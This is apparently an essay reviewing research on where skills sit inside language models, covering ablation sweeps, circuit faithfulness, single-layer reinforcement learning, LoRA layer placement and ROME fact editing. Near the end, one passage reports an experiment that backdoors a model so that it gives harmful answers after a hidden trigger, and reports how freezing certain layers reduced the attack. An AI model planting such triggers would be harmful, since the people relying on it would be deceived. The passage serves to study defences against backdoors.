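Removing a bottleneck for one skill should leave other skills mostly intact. Wang checked this by measuring how well GPT-2 predicted ordinary text with the 30 heads removed. The loss rose by 0.51, or about 67% higher perplexity, so the heads matter outside the copying test. Some of that increase is expected, since ordinary text also contains repetition. Removing only the five induction heads raised the loss by 0.09.

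Testing a circuit on closely related tasks is a stricter check. *GKnow* (2026) examined how models predict gender from stereotypes and from pronouns. The circuit found for the stereotype task was more faithful on the pronoun task than the pronoun task's own circuit, so naming it after the stereotype task would be misleading.

For a layer that seems critical for mathematics, a good comparison is another task with written answers of similar length. If ablating the layer lowers both scores, the layer may be needed for writing coherent text in general.

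### New examples and repeated searches

When an experimenter tests the removal of each of 32 layers, luck can make the worst removal look critical, just as it can make the best one look helpful. Suppose removing any one of the layers truly lowers accuracy by 2 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest measured drop will then be about 12 points on average, but the same layer's drop on new examples will average 2 points. An experimenter should therefore choose the layer on one set of examples and measure the drop from removing it on another.

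Circuits need the same checks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one version of a task and tested them on the others. Of 59 circuits found by the simple gradient method EAP, 17 scored below 0.3 on the version they were found on. When a circuit doesn't explain its own version of the task, its failure on a reworded one means little. Averaging over many examples also matters, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a circuit's faithfulness on a single example can rise and fall as connections are added.

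Agreement across seeds is harder to interpret. Seth and colleagues repeated their searches on three samples of examples, and the circuits overlapped by 80% to 92% (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because each circuit kept about 70% of the model, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Low overlap between circuits also doesn't prove that the mechanism has changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits looked different, even when the search was repeated with the same kind of token. But connections specific to one kind of token generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections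 shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing every circuit on every condition before claiming that two circuits work differently, and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. They also warn against scoring a circuit with every outgoing connection from a selected component, rather than only the selected connections, because this can raise accuracy by as much as 85 points. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

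### Pairs and windows

Single ablations can miss most of an effect, as they did for the 30 heads in GPT-2 small. Five of these are induction heads, and one attends to the previous token. Removing the previous-token head alone destroyed only 1.9% of the copying improvement, and removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%. When Wang removed these 25 heads together, the loss was 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the two separate losses.

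Removing the five induction heads from GPT-2 small eliminated 60.8% of the improvement. In GPT-2 medium, removing the top five eliminated only 4.7%, while removing the whole group they belonged to eliminated 93.4%. A search limited to single heads or the five most obvious ones would have missed most of what the larger model uses.

An experimenter can remove windows of two to four neighboring layers and compare each with windows of the same length elsewhere, since removing longer windows does more damage almost anywhere. Testing every pair of layers can catch distant layers that can replace each other, and it is often feasible. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so if each layer has 32 heads, testing every pair takes about half as many ablations as testing every head.

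## How much of full fine-tuning can a single layer recover?

Ablating a layer shows how a model performs without it, but measuring how much the layer could add requires training it. Researchers have done this by training one layer, or a few neighboring ones, while freezing the rest, and comparing the result with training the whole model. In reinforcement learning, training one well-chosen layer has often matched full training. Results are more mixed in supervised training, where a model learns from worked examples.

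### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, worked mainly with image classifiers that had to adapt to a new kind of data from a small number of labeled examples. A common approach was to train only the last few layers, in order to keep the general features that earlier layers compute. Lee and colleagues allowed any small group of neighboring layers. If θ_i stands for the weights of layer i and S for the chosen group, surgical fine-tuning means solving

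minimize L_target(θ_1, …, θ_n) over the θ_i with i in S

where L_target is the error on the new data and every weight outside S keeps its old value. Full fine-tuning is the case where S contains all n layers.

The best part to train depended on how the new data differed from the old:

| What changes | Example | Best part to train |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The same kinds of photos, but corrupted | First block |
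| The features | The same classes, but with different subtypes, such as other vegetables | A middle block |
| The output | The same images, with label y changed to 9 − y | Last layer |

In each case, training only the best block beat full fine-tuning. On corrupted images, training only the first block led by almost 3% on average, and the lead shrank as the number of labeled examples grew.

The reversed labels are the easiest case to understand. The old classifier still computes the right features but maps them to the wrong labels. Reversing the order of the ten rows in its last matrix would correct it. That layer worked correctly until the labels changed, so the limiting layer depends on the new task as well as on the model.

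Lee and colleagues found the same dependence in a vision transformer. On tissue images from different hospitals, the model's accuracy was 86.2% before fine-tuning, 92.3% after full fine-tuning, and 95.6% when they trained only the embedding, which turns the image into vectors. On satellite images, training the embedding raised accuracy only from 35.5% to 36.0%, while training the last three layers raised it to 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning.

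Their explanation is that with little data, full fine-tuning overwrites useful information in layers that didn't need to change. In the most extreme example, a classifier adapted to a stream of corrupted photos without labels. Updating all the weights reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

Lee and colleagues chose layers automatically using the relative gradient norm, the size of a layer's gradient divided by the size of its weights. A high value means that fitting the new data requires a large change relative to the layer's existing weights. Training the layers with high values beat full fine-tuning but did no better than picking the best layers by hand.

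### Layer contribution

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, ran the same kind of comparison on language models during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and the updates make rewarded answers more likely. The researchers trained each layer by itself and calculated its layer contribution:

C(k) = (S_k − S_base) / (S_full − S_base)

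S_base is the model's score before training, S_full its score after training all the weights, and S_k its score after training only layer k. A value of 0 means that training the layer did not improve the score, 1 means that it matched full training, and anything above 1 means that it did better than full training.

网易's *单层RL超越全参数训练，跨任务跨模型跨算法全部验证* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for Qwen3-1.7B. The model averaged 44.1% on four sets of mathematics problems before training and 50.8% after full training. Training only layer 10 brought it to 51.8%, and training only layer 24, the weakest, brought it to 46.1%:

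C(10) = (51.8 − 44.1) / (50.8 − 44.1) = 7.7 / 6.7 ≈ 1.15

C(24) = (46.1 − 44.1) / (50.8 − 44.1) = 2.0 / 6.7 ≈ 0.30

The study's own values are 1.14 and 0.28, presumably because it used unrounded scores.

The comparison was fairly even. Each single-layer run passed the gradient through the whole network but updated only one layer. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for full training and then used the same rate for every single-layer run. If this favored either method, it favored full training. Changing the learning rate didn't change the ranking of the layers.

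They repeated the experiment on seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 families, including Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of another company's reasoning model. The tasks were mathematics, programming and ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model does chores through text commands. They used three algorithms. GRPO has the model write several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Dr. GRPO changes how it normalizes the scores. GiGPO compares individual steps as well as whole attempts, which suits tasks with many actions.

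In all seven models, the layers around the middle contributed most, and those near the input and output contributed much less. According to 网易, the peak is 40% to 60% of the way through the network. That range can only be approximate, since layer 10 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B is a little before the 40% mark. Layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, algorithms and the two model families.

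The middle-layer pattern is better supported than the claim that one layer can beat full training. Layer 10 led full training by only 1 point, and it was the best of 28 attempts, so luck may account for some of the lead. The formula also magnifies small errors when full training gains little, and here a 1-point error in S_k would shift the contribution by 0.15. The 5.7-point gap between layers 10 and 24 is harder to attribute to chance, especially as the same rise and fall appeared in every model. But two rankings can correlate strongly just because both peak in the middle, so the correlation doesn't mean that the best layer is the same for every task.

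### Evidence from outside the Qwen family

All seven models came from Qwen, so the pattern could reflect how one company trains its models. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that GRPO changed a model's internal states most around layer 12 and comparatively little in the early and late layers. This fits the pattern, but the model was also a Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters. A large change in a layer also doesn't show that training that layer would bring a large gain.

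In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested single-layer training on a different kind of model, one that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Their main model, π0.5, has two stacks of 18 layers. One handles images and language, and the other, the action expert, produces the movements. They trained each of the 36 layers separately on five simulated tasks that the robot completed 40% to 60% of the time before training.

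Training only layer 14 of the action expert did about as well as training both stacks, and layers 13 to 16, all about three-quarters of the way up or higher, gave competitive results. The choice of layer mattered less in the action expert than in the language stack. On one task, training a single action expert layer gave a final success rate between 88% and 95%, depending on the layer, while training a single language layer gave between 49% and 93%.

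In two other robot models, training one late action layer was also competitive with full training. On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed 30 out of 30 attempts at each of three precise tasks with either method. These scores can't rule out a small difference between the methods, because a robot that fails almost 10% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

The robot experiment is only a partial replication because two additional networks learned alongside the robot model, one adjusting its proposed movements and the other scoring them, so a single layer wasn't doing all the learning. The robot model still improved on all five simulated tasks when Jia and colleagues tested it without those networks. The training method also differed, since the robot model learned by imitating movements that the whole system had collected, whereas the Qwen models learned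 directly from rewards. The robot results support the idea that one layer can be enough, but not that the best layer is in the middle.

### Is the skill located in that layer?

A change in one layer takes effect through all the layers above it. So even if training layer 10 alone teaches a model as much mathematics as training every layer, the skill isn't necessarily located in layer 10. When Jia and colleagues trained a single action layer, the later, frozen layers began to attend more to the robot's movements and less to the instruction. This happened because their input had changed, so the new behavior depended on those layers too.

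Full training doesn't concentrate its changes in the middle either. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, but the changes were spread at similar rates over nearly all the weight matrices. The exception was the normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream and hardly changed. The change to each matrix was almost always full-rank, so unlike a LoRA correction, it wasn't confined to a few directions. Training only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model as full training.

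These results are consistent with the single-layer experiments, because full training sends a gradient to every matrix and can change some that didn't need to change. The number of weights that change also depends on the training method. *Do We Need Adam?* replaced the usual optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain gradient descent. Reinforcement learning worked at least as well while changing fewer than 0.02% of the weights.

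Training a random choice of weights tests more directly whether location matters. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights in three models, on two kinds of task, and matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning. Different random selections all succeeded, which would be surprising if only one special set of weights could carry the improvement. Any two selections shared less than 0.5% of the weights they covered between them, but this is about the overlap expected by chance, since two random selections of 1% share 0.01% of all the weights and together cover 1.99%, which gives 0.5%.

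Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v_1P_1 + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from breaking W down into its strongest input and output directions, and the P matrices are random. Training keeps all of these fixed and adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u. Weight matrices in different layers can share these numbers, so a few numbers can change the whole model.

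Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen parameters can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had most of the abilities it needed, and training changed how it used them.

Some of the improvement may have come from presenting answers better rather than solving more problems. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues used harder training problems and took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from earlier work. The same Qwen model started at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and training 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full training. By the formula for layer contribution, training 13 numbers spread over the model recovered (50.1 − 40.3)/(55.2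 − 40.3), or 66%, of the gain from full training. Training 196 numbers recovered 87%.

Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's general training may have included similar problems. If so, small updates might look more powerful in Qwen than in other language models, which is a reason to repeat the single-layer study on those models.

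Tiny updates help explain why one layer can be enough, but not why layer 24 did so much worse than layer 10. Layer 24 has tens of millions of weights, so it is unlikely to have lacked capacity. A late layer may have too few layers after it to influence. If so, the middle layers are good places to change how a model uses its abilities, and the abilities themselves may be spread over many layers.

### Supervised training

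Tiny updates did much less in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers word for word. Training the same 13 numbers brought Qwen2.5 to only 83% on GSM8K, and training 120 brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because an example answer contains many details that have nothing to do with being right, such as its phrasing, and the training data doesn't indicate which details matter. In reinforcement learning, each answer is marked only right or wrong, so four answers to a problem provide at most four bits of useful information, which a small update can store.

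This would lead one to expect a single layer to do worse in supervised training, but a group of layers can still do well. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided OLMo 2 models of four sizes into five equal segments and applied LoRA to different combinations, keeping the number of trained weights nearly constant. On GSM8K, the best combinations excluded both ends of the model:

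| Model | Segments trained in the best combination | Accuracy | LoRA on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Second | 37.5% | 28% |
| 13 billion | Second to fourth | 30% | 27% |
| 32 billion | Second and third | 32% | 29% |

Training only the first segment gave 22% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% on the 32-billion-parameter model. Training only the last segment of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers. For another test, which involved judging toxic text, the researchers divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten segments. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last.

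The poor results at the output end are fairly convincing. The advantage over ordinary LoRA is less certain, because the best combination differed between models and was picked from several each time. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. Replacing middle layers raised accuracy on MMLU by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the first or last fifth lowered it by 0.1 or 0.2. They read this as support for the middle layers, but such small differences are very weak evidence.

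Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, got different results when they applied LoRA to only five layers. They ranked the layers by projected residual norm, which estimates how much of the model's error each layer could correct, and approximated it by dividing the size of a layer's gradient by the typical size of its activations. The norm was highest near the input and fell with depth, so choosing layers by rank was roughly the same as choosing them by position.

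| Layers with LoRA | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five near the input | 75.8% | 79.4% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Five in the middle | 70.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Five near the output | 61.3% | 74.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Five spread evenly | 68.4% | 79.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| All layers | 70.4% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 39.3% |

For Qwen on GSM8K, training only five layers near the input beat applying LoRA to all the layers. Across two models and four tests, this was the only one of eight comparisons in which any choice of five layers won. For Llama 2 on arithmetic, no choice of five layers came close to training every layer.

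The number of trained weights may explain some of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues gave each chosen layer the same LoRA correction as in the all-layer version, so their five-layer runs trained far fewer weights. Their poor results for Llama 2 could reflect too few trained weights as well as a poor choice of layers. But the number of weights can't explain why five early layers beat five middle ones in Qwen, since those groups were the same size.

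Xu and colleagues also compared these placements with random ones, using two versions of GPT-2 that wrote descriptions from structured data. Four layers from the middle of the ranking did best in four of six comparisons, and evenly spread layers did best in the other two. In the larger version, four random layers came within about 2% of the best score every time. Choosing layers from the wrong end of the model clearly hurt performance, but the exact choice among reasonable layers made little difference.

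### Why the last layers change most

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, supervised training changed the weights of the last layers most, but training the middle layers gave better results. For the OLMo 2 models, training the whole model once and picking the layers that changed most would therefore have selected the wrong layers.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) investigated where this pattern comes from, using 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa compared the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning at seven depths and fitted a straight line to the amount of change. The change increased toward the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, which covered transformers, a recurrent network and Mamba.

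The last layers are closest to the point where the training program computes the error, and they often receive larger gradients. To see whether that was the whole explanation, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

This keeps the direction of each layer's update but removes the differences in size. If the pattern came only from larger updates, it should disappear.

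With equal updates, the change still increased with depth in 10 of 12 cases for models whose MLP sublayer receives the attention sublayer's output, as in GPT-2. It increased in only 2 of 8 cases for models whose two sublayers read the same input, as in Pythia. The smallest Pythia, trained to predict the next token, had a slope of 0.131 under ordinary training and zero with equal updates. But the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia had a slope of 0.265 with equal updates, so the difference between the two designs doesn't seem to hold at larger sizes.

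Even if a slope survives the test, the last layers may not be special. The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so its difference from the original could grow with depth if all the layers changed equally. Neither version of the test measures whether the changes improved the model.

Gradients before training aren't a reliable guide either. For Qwen on GSM8K, Xu and colleagues found the largest raw gradients in the middle layers and the smallest in the early layers, but training the early layers worked best. Dividing the gradients by the size of the weights, as Lee and colleagues did, or of the activations corrects for differences in scale. But the layers with the highest projected residual norm did worse than middle layers in all six GPT-2 comparisons. Xu and colleagues think this is because activations in early layers vary along only a few directions, which makes those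 layers harder to train.

The best layer to train can depend on the optimizer. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) trained models without gradients, by making small random changes to the weights, observing whether the error rose or fell, and updating the weights accordingly. Across two model families and nine tasks, training one early layer this way often matched or beat training the whole model by the same method. When the researchers used ordinary gradients in a matched comparison, the advantage was much less concentrated in one layer. They explain that a random change to an early layer passes through many later ones, so it affects the error more and gives the method a clearer signal. The early layer's advantage therefore came partly from the training method, and someone training with gradients would have less reason to choose that layer.

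## Is the layer that ablation singles out the best one to train?

Finding the best layer to train by training each one separately takes one training run per layer. An ablation sweep takes no training, so it would be a valuable shortcut if training helped most at the layers whose removal does the most damage. This is sometimes true, but the tests so far give little reason to rely on it.

### Damage and room for improvement

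Suppose a model answers questions in two stages and is right only if both succeed. The first succeeds 99% of the time and the second 60%, independently, so the model is right 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4% of the time. Ablating either stage reduces accuracy to zero, a loss of 59.4 points. But perfecting the first stage would raise accuracy only to 60%, a gain of 0.6 points, while perfecting the second would raise it to 99%, a gain of 39.6 points.

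Ablation can even rank the stages in the wrong order. If the model guesses correctly a quarter of the time without the second stage, removing that stage lowers accuracy to 0.99 × 0.25, or about 24.8%. That is a drop of 34.7 points, compared with 59.4 for removing the first stage, which has almost no room to improve.

Even knowing that the second stage makes the mistakes wouldn't settle which layer to train, because training a different layer might correct them.

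### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known evidence comes from attempts to edit single facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that hold a fact are the best ones to edit when changing it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
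2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but restore the saved outputs of a few neighboring MLP sublayers at one token position.
4. Record the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that returns. Repeat this for every layer and position.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by altering one matrix W in one MLP sublayer. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns a key k, a vector representing the subject, into a value that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME first finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then adjusts W so that k produces v*. The simplest such adjustment is

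W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, while any key at right angles to k gives the same value as before. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects' keys to limit side effects. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because causal tracing averaged over many facts pointed to the early and middle layers.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

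Individual facts can differ greatly from the average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many seemed to be stored well outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine layers. One edit, for example, was meant to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

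At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicted an edit's score:

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew which layer they had edited, knowing where tracing had located the fact told them almost nothing more.

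These figures exaggerate the contrast because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

The finding also holds for editing methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one MLP sublayer or five neighboring ones. Across all the methods and tasks, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for the tracing effect to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

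They also tried other tasks, in case inserting a false fact was a poor match for tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, and made the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised. In the task most like causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Only this task showed a clear positive relationship, and tracing added only about 3 points there. Always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results. They reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zeroing representations instead of restoring them, a method closer to ablation.

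Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If the layers that hold a fact add 6 to the logit of "Spain", an edit elsewhere that adds 10 to the logit of "Sweden" can change the answer without changing the stored fact. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

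Tracing did help choose which token position to edit. It identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better there than at other positions.

This study used GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are far less capable than current models, and its prompts were short English statements of fact. Changing a fact is also easier than improving a skill, because an edit only has to produce one new answer, while better arithmetic has to carry over to problems that weren't in the training data. More recent experiments have therefore tested the same inference with fine-tuning.

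### Ablation damage and fine-tuning

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* They skipped each layer to measure its ablation damage, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA and measured how much each layer's weights changed. They did this on ten tasks with ten transformers, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the two rankings of the layers by rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

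The average correlation was −0.31. All eight models with up to 14 billion parameters had negative correlations, ranging from −0.06 for Qwen3-14B to −0.74 for the smallest Llama. The two largest models had correlations close to zero. Skipping early layers tended to do the most damage, while late layers changed most in training. Layer 0 accounts for only part of the negative correlation, since leaving it out moved the average to −0.26. The correlations also stayed negative when Abbes and colleagues retrained the eight smaller models without LoRA, updating all their weights.

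Zhao and colleagues found that the layers that change most can be poor ones to train, so the size of a layer's update is not a reliable measure of its contribution.

Abbes and colleagues explain the negative correlation partly by curvature, which is how sharply the error rises as weights move away from their best values. For a single weight w with gradient g and curvature h, changing the weight by δ changes the error by about

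gδ + ½hδ²

Removing the weight sets δ to −w, so the damage is about ½hw² − gw. Training moves the weight to the lowest point of the curve, at δ = −g/h, which reduces the error by g²/(2h). Higher curvature therefore increases the damage from removal and reduces the gain from training.

For example, suppose two weights each have a value of 2 and a gradient of 1. If the first has a curvature of 10, removing it raises the error by 18 and training it lowers the error by 0.05. If the second has a curvature of 2, removing it raises the error by 2 and training it lowers the error by 0.25. Removing the first weight therefore does nine times as much damage as removing the second, even though training it gives only a fifth of the gain.

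The formula is reliable only for small changes, and removing a layer is a large one. But a rough measure of curvature in real transformers followed the predicted pattern, tending to be higher in layers whose removal hurt performance a lot and lower in layers that changed a lot.

Abbes and colleagues also trained the layers themselves. In one experiment, they applied LoRA either to the six layers with the most ablation damage or to the six with the least, then averaged accuracy over several multiple-choice tests:

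| Model | Trained the six most damaging layers | Trained the six least damaging layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.4% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 51.7% |

The ablation ranking led to the worse choice in Qwen and the better one in Llama. In a seven-task comparison that also included written answers, the layers whose ablation did the most damage won three times in Qwen and four times in Llama, while the top layers of a random ranking won four times in each.

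Some tasks may be exceptions. Training the most damaging layers gave the better result in nine of the ten transformers on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, but in only two on LongBench, which uses long documents. If every comparison were a coin flip, at least one of the ten tasks would have nine or more wins about 10% of the time, so the SQuAD result is suggestive but could be luck.

### The drop and recovery tests

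The strongest evidence that ablation finds the best part of a model to train comes from Shao and colleagues, who divided two models into stages and looked for the stage that limits performance. They degrade one stage in a drop test and everything else in a recovery test. When the two tests disagree, the researchers subtract the drop accuracy from the recovery accuracy and choose the stage with the largest difference. They tried each model on four sets of problems, and the chosen stage was the best one to train in all eight cases.

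In seven of those cases, though, it was also by far the longest stage, with 18 to 23 layers, while the first and last stages had only two or three. Lowering the precision of more layers tends to do more damage, and training more layers gives the model more weights to adjust, so length alone could explain why the two results agree. Picking the longest stage without running any test would also have been right in those seven cases.

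The exception was Llama 3 on GSM8K:

| Stage | Layers | Accuracy with this stage degraded | Accuracy with the rest degraded | Difference | Accuracy after training this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–1 | 60.3% | 63.4% | 3.1 | 74.0% |
| Active middle | 2–21 | 59.0% | 60.9% | 2.0 | 67.9% |
| Idle middle | 22–29 | 62.0% | 62.2% | 0.2 | 65.2% |
| Last | 30–31 | 61.4% | 63.3% | 1.9 | 56.5% |

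Training two layers beat training twenty by about 6 points, much more than the variation between runs, and length can't explain the difference. But the recovery test barely separated the best stage to train (63.4%) from the worst (63.3%). The active middle stage ranked highest on the drop test. The combined score ranked the best stage first, but by only about one point, while individual accuracies varied between runs by 1 to 2.5 points.

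Training even the best stage can also lower accuracy. For Qwen2, it reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 75.8%. A more convincing experiment would compare many blocks of the same length and check whether the drop and recovery scores predict the gain from training each one.

### Retraining a damaged layer

Wietrzykowski also used his noise test on SmolLM2-135M to see how well layers recover from damage. After adding noise to one layer, he froze all the others and trained the noisy layer for up to 200 steps. He tested 13 layers. The table lists eight, ordered by how much ablating each one damaged the model in his ablation sweep. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6.

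| Layer | Rise in perplexity when replaced | Perplexity with noise | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63,419% | 4,323 | 175.9 |
| 10 | 9,871% | 58.7 | 42.2 |
| 1 | 2,737% | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| 8 | 2,396% | 58.4 | 35.6 |
| 27 | 135% | 27.7 | 19.8 |
| 24 | 115% | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 13% | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 18.5 | 17.6 |

Wietrzykowski concludes that more important layers recover more slowly and should therefore receive more training. Layer 11 fits this description, since perplexity was still 7.8 times the baseline after retraining. One could just as well conclude that layer 11 is a bad choice when only a little training is possible.

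Layer 11 also had much more to recover than the others. It is fairer to compare layers that the noise harmed about equally. Layers 1, 8 and 10 all started between 54 and 59. Replacing layer 10 had done the most damage, but its recovery fell between those of the other two. Layers 3, 24 and 27 all started near 27. The two critical layers, 24 and 27, ended up better than the intact model, while the supposedly redundant layer 3 didn't improve at all. So these comparisons don't support a simple rule that more critical layers recover better, or that they recover worse.

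Even a clear pattern in a repair test would not show which layer is best to fine-tune, because the noise creates the errors that training then removes, and the layer's old weights guarantee that a better solution exists. In the two-stage example, damaging the first stage until it works only half the time lowers the model's accuracy to 30%. Retraining that stage could restore accuracy to 59.4%, a gain of 29.4 points, whereas training it while it was intact could gain at most 0.6 points.

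For six of the 13 layers, perplexity ended below its original value, which repair alone can't explain. Wietrzykowski had classed three of the six as redundant, one as important and two as critical. Training the same layers without adding noise would show whether they can improve the intact model.

Training the remaining layers can make up for many missing ones, so a layer whose removal does great damage is not necessarily the only place to make an improvement. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of a model's layers and fine-tuned the rest with LoRA. After that, it made little difference how they had chosen which layers to remove. When they removed half the layers, the choice still mattered. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the repaired model scored 42.2 when they had chosen layers by measured accuracy, 31.2 by cosine similarity and 20.5 at random. They picked the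 best training epoch using the test questions, which inflates all three scores.

### Undoing the update instead of removing the layer

A more relevant kind of ablation for this question is to fine-tune the whole model, return a few layers to their old weights, and measure how much of the improvement disappears. This tests what those layers learned during fine-tuning rather than everything they do.

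Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, did this with five models and five datasets. For each model, the ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.87. They could also largely predict the ranking before fine-tuning, because the layers where the model's internal representations changed most sharply were usually the ones whose updates mattered most. The prediction worked for models that had already learned to follow instructions, but much less well for the base version of Llama 2.

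They then used the prediction to choose layers for training. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, training the five layers with the sharpest changes reduced the error on new examples faster than training the five with the smallest changes. Over the first 50 steps, it did nearly as well as training the whole model. The sharpest changes were between layers 8 and 14, with very little change after layer 15, so the experiment may mostly compare middle layers with later ones.

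Freezing the same layers had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that taught it to give harmful answers after a hidden trigger. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time when they trained every layer, 17.7% when they froze the five layers with the smallest changes, and 9.0% when they froze the five with the sharpest changes. Even then, the model could still learn some of the behavior in its other layers.

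*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two tests on 7-billion-parameter models that learned to rank results by relevance. Removing the LoRA updates from groups of layers did the most harm in layers 6 to 18. Keeping the updates in only one group recovered the most improvement when that group was in layers 9 to 18. Both tests point to the middle of the model, as the single-layer reinforcement learning experiments did.

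Researchers have also looked for the updates that matter in alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn a mask m with one entry for each layer:

new weights of layer l = old weights + m_l × update

A mask entry of 1 keeps the layer's update, and 0 removes it. Abbes and colleagues report that the masks for different alignment datasets overlapped heavily. This method ranks updates by usefulness, but training must produce those updates first, so unlike an ablation sweep, the method can't replace a training run.

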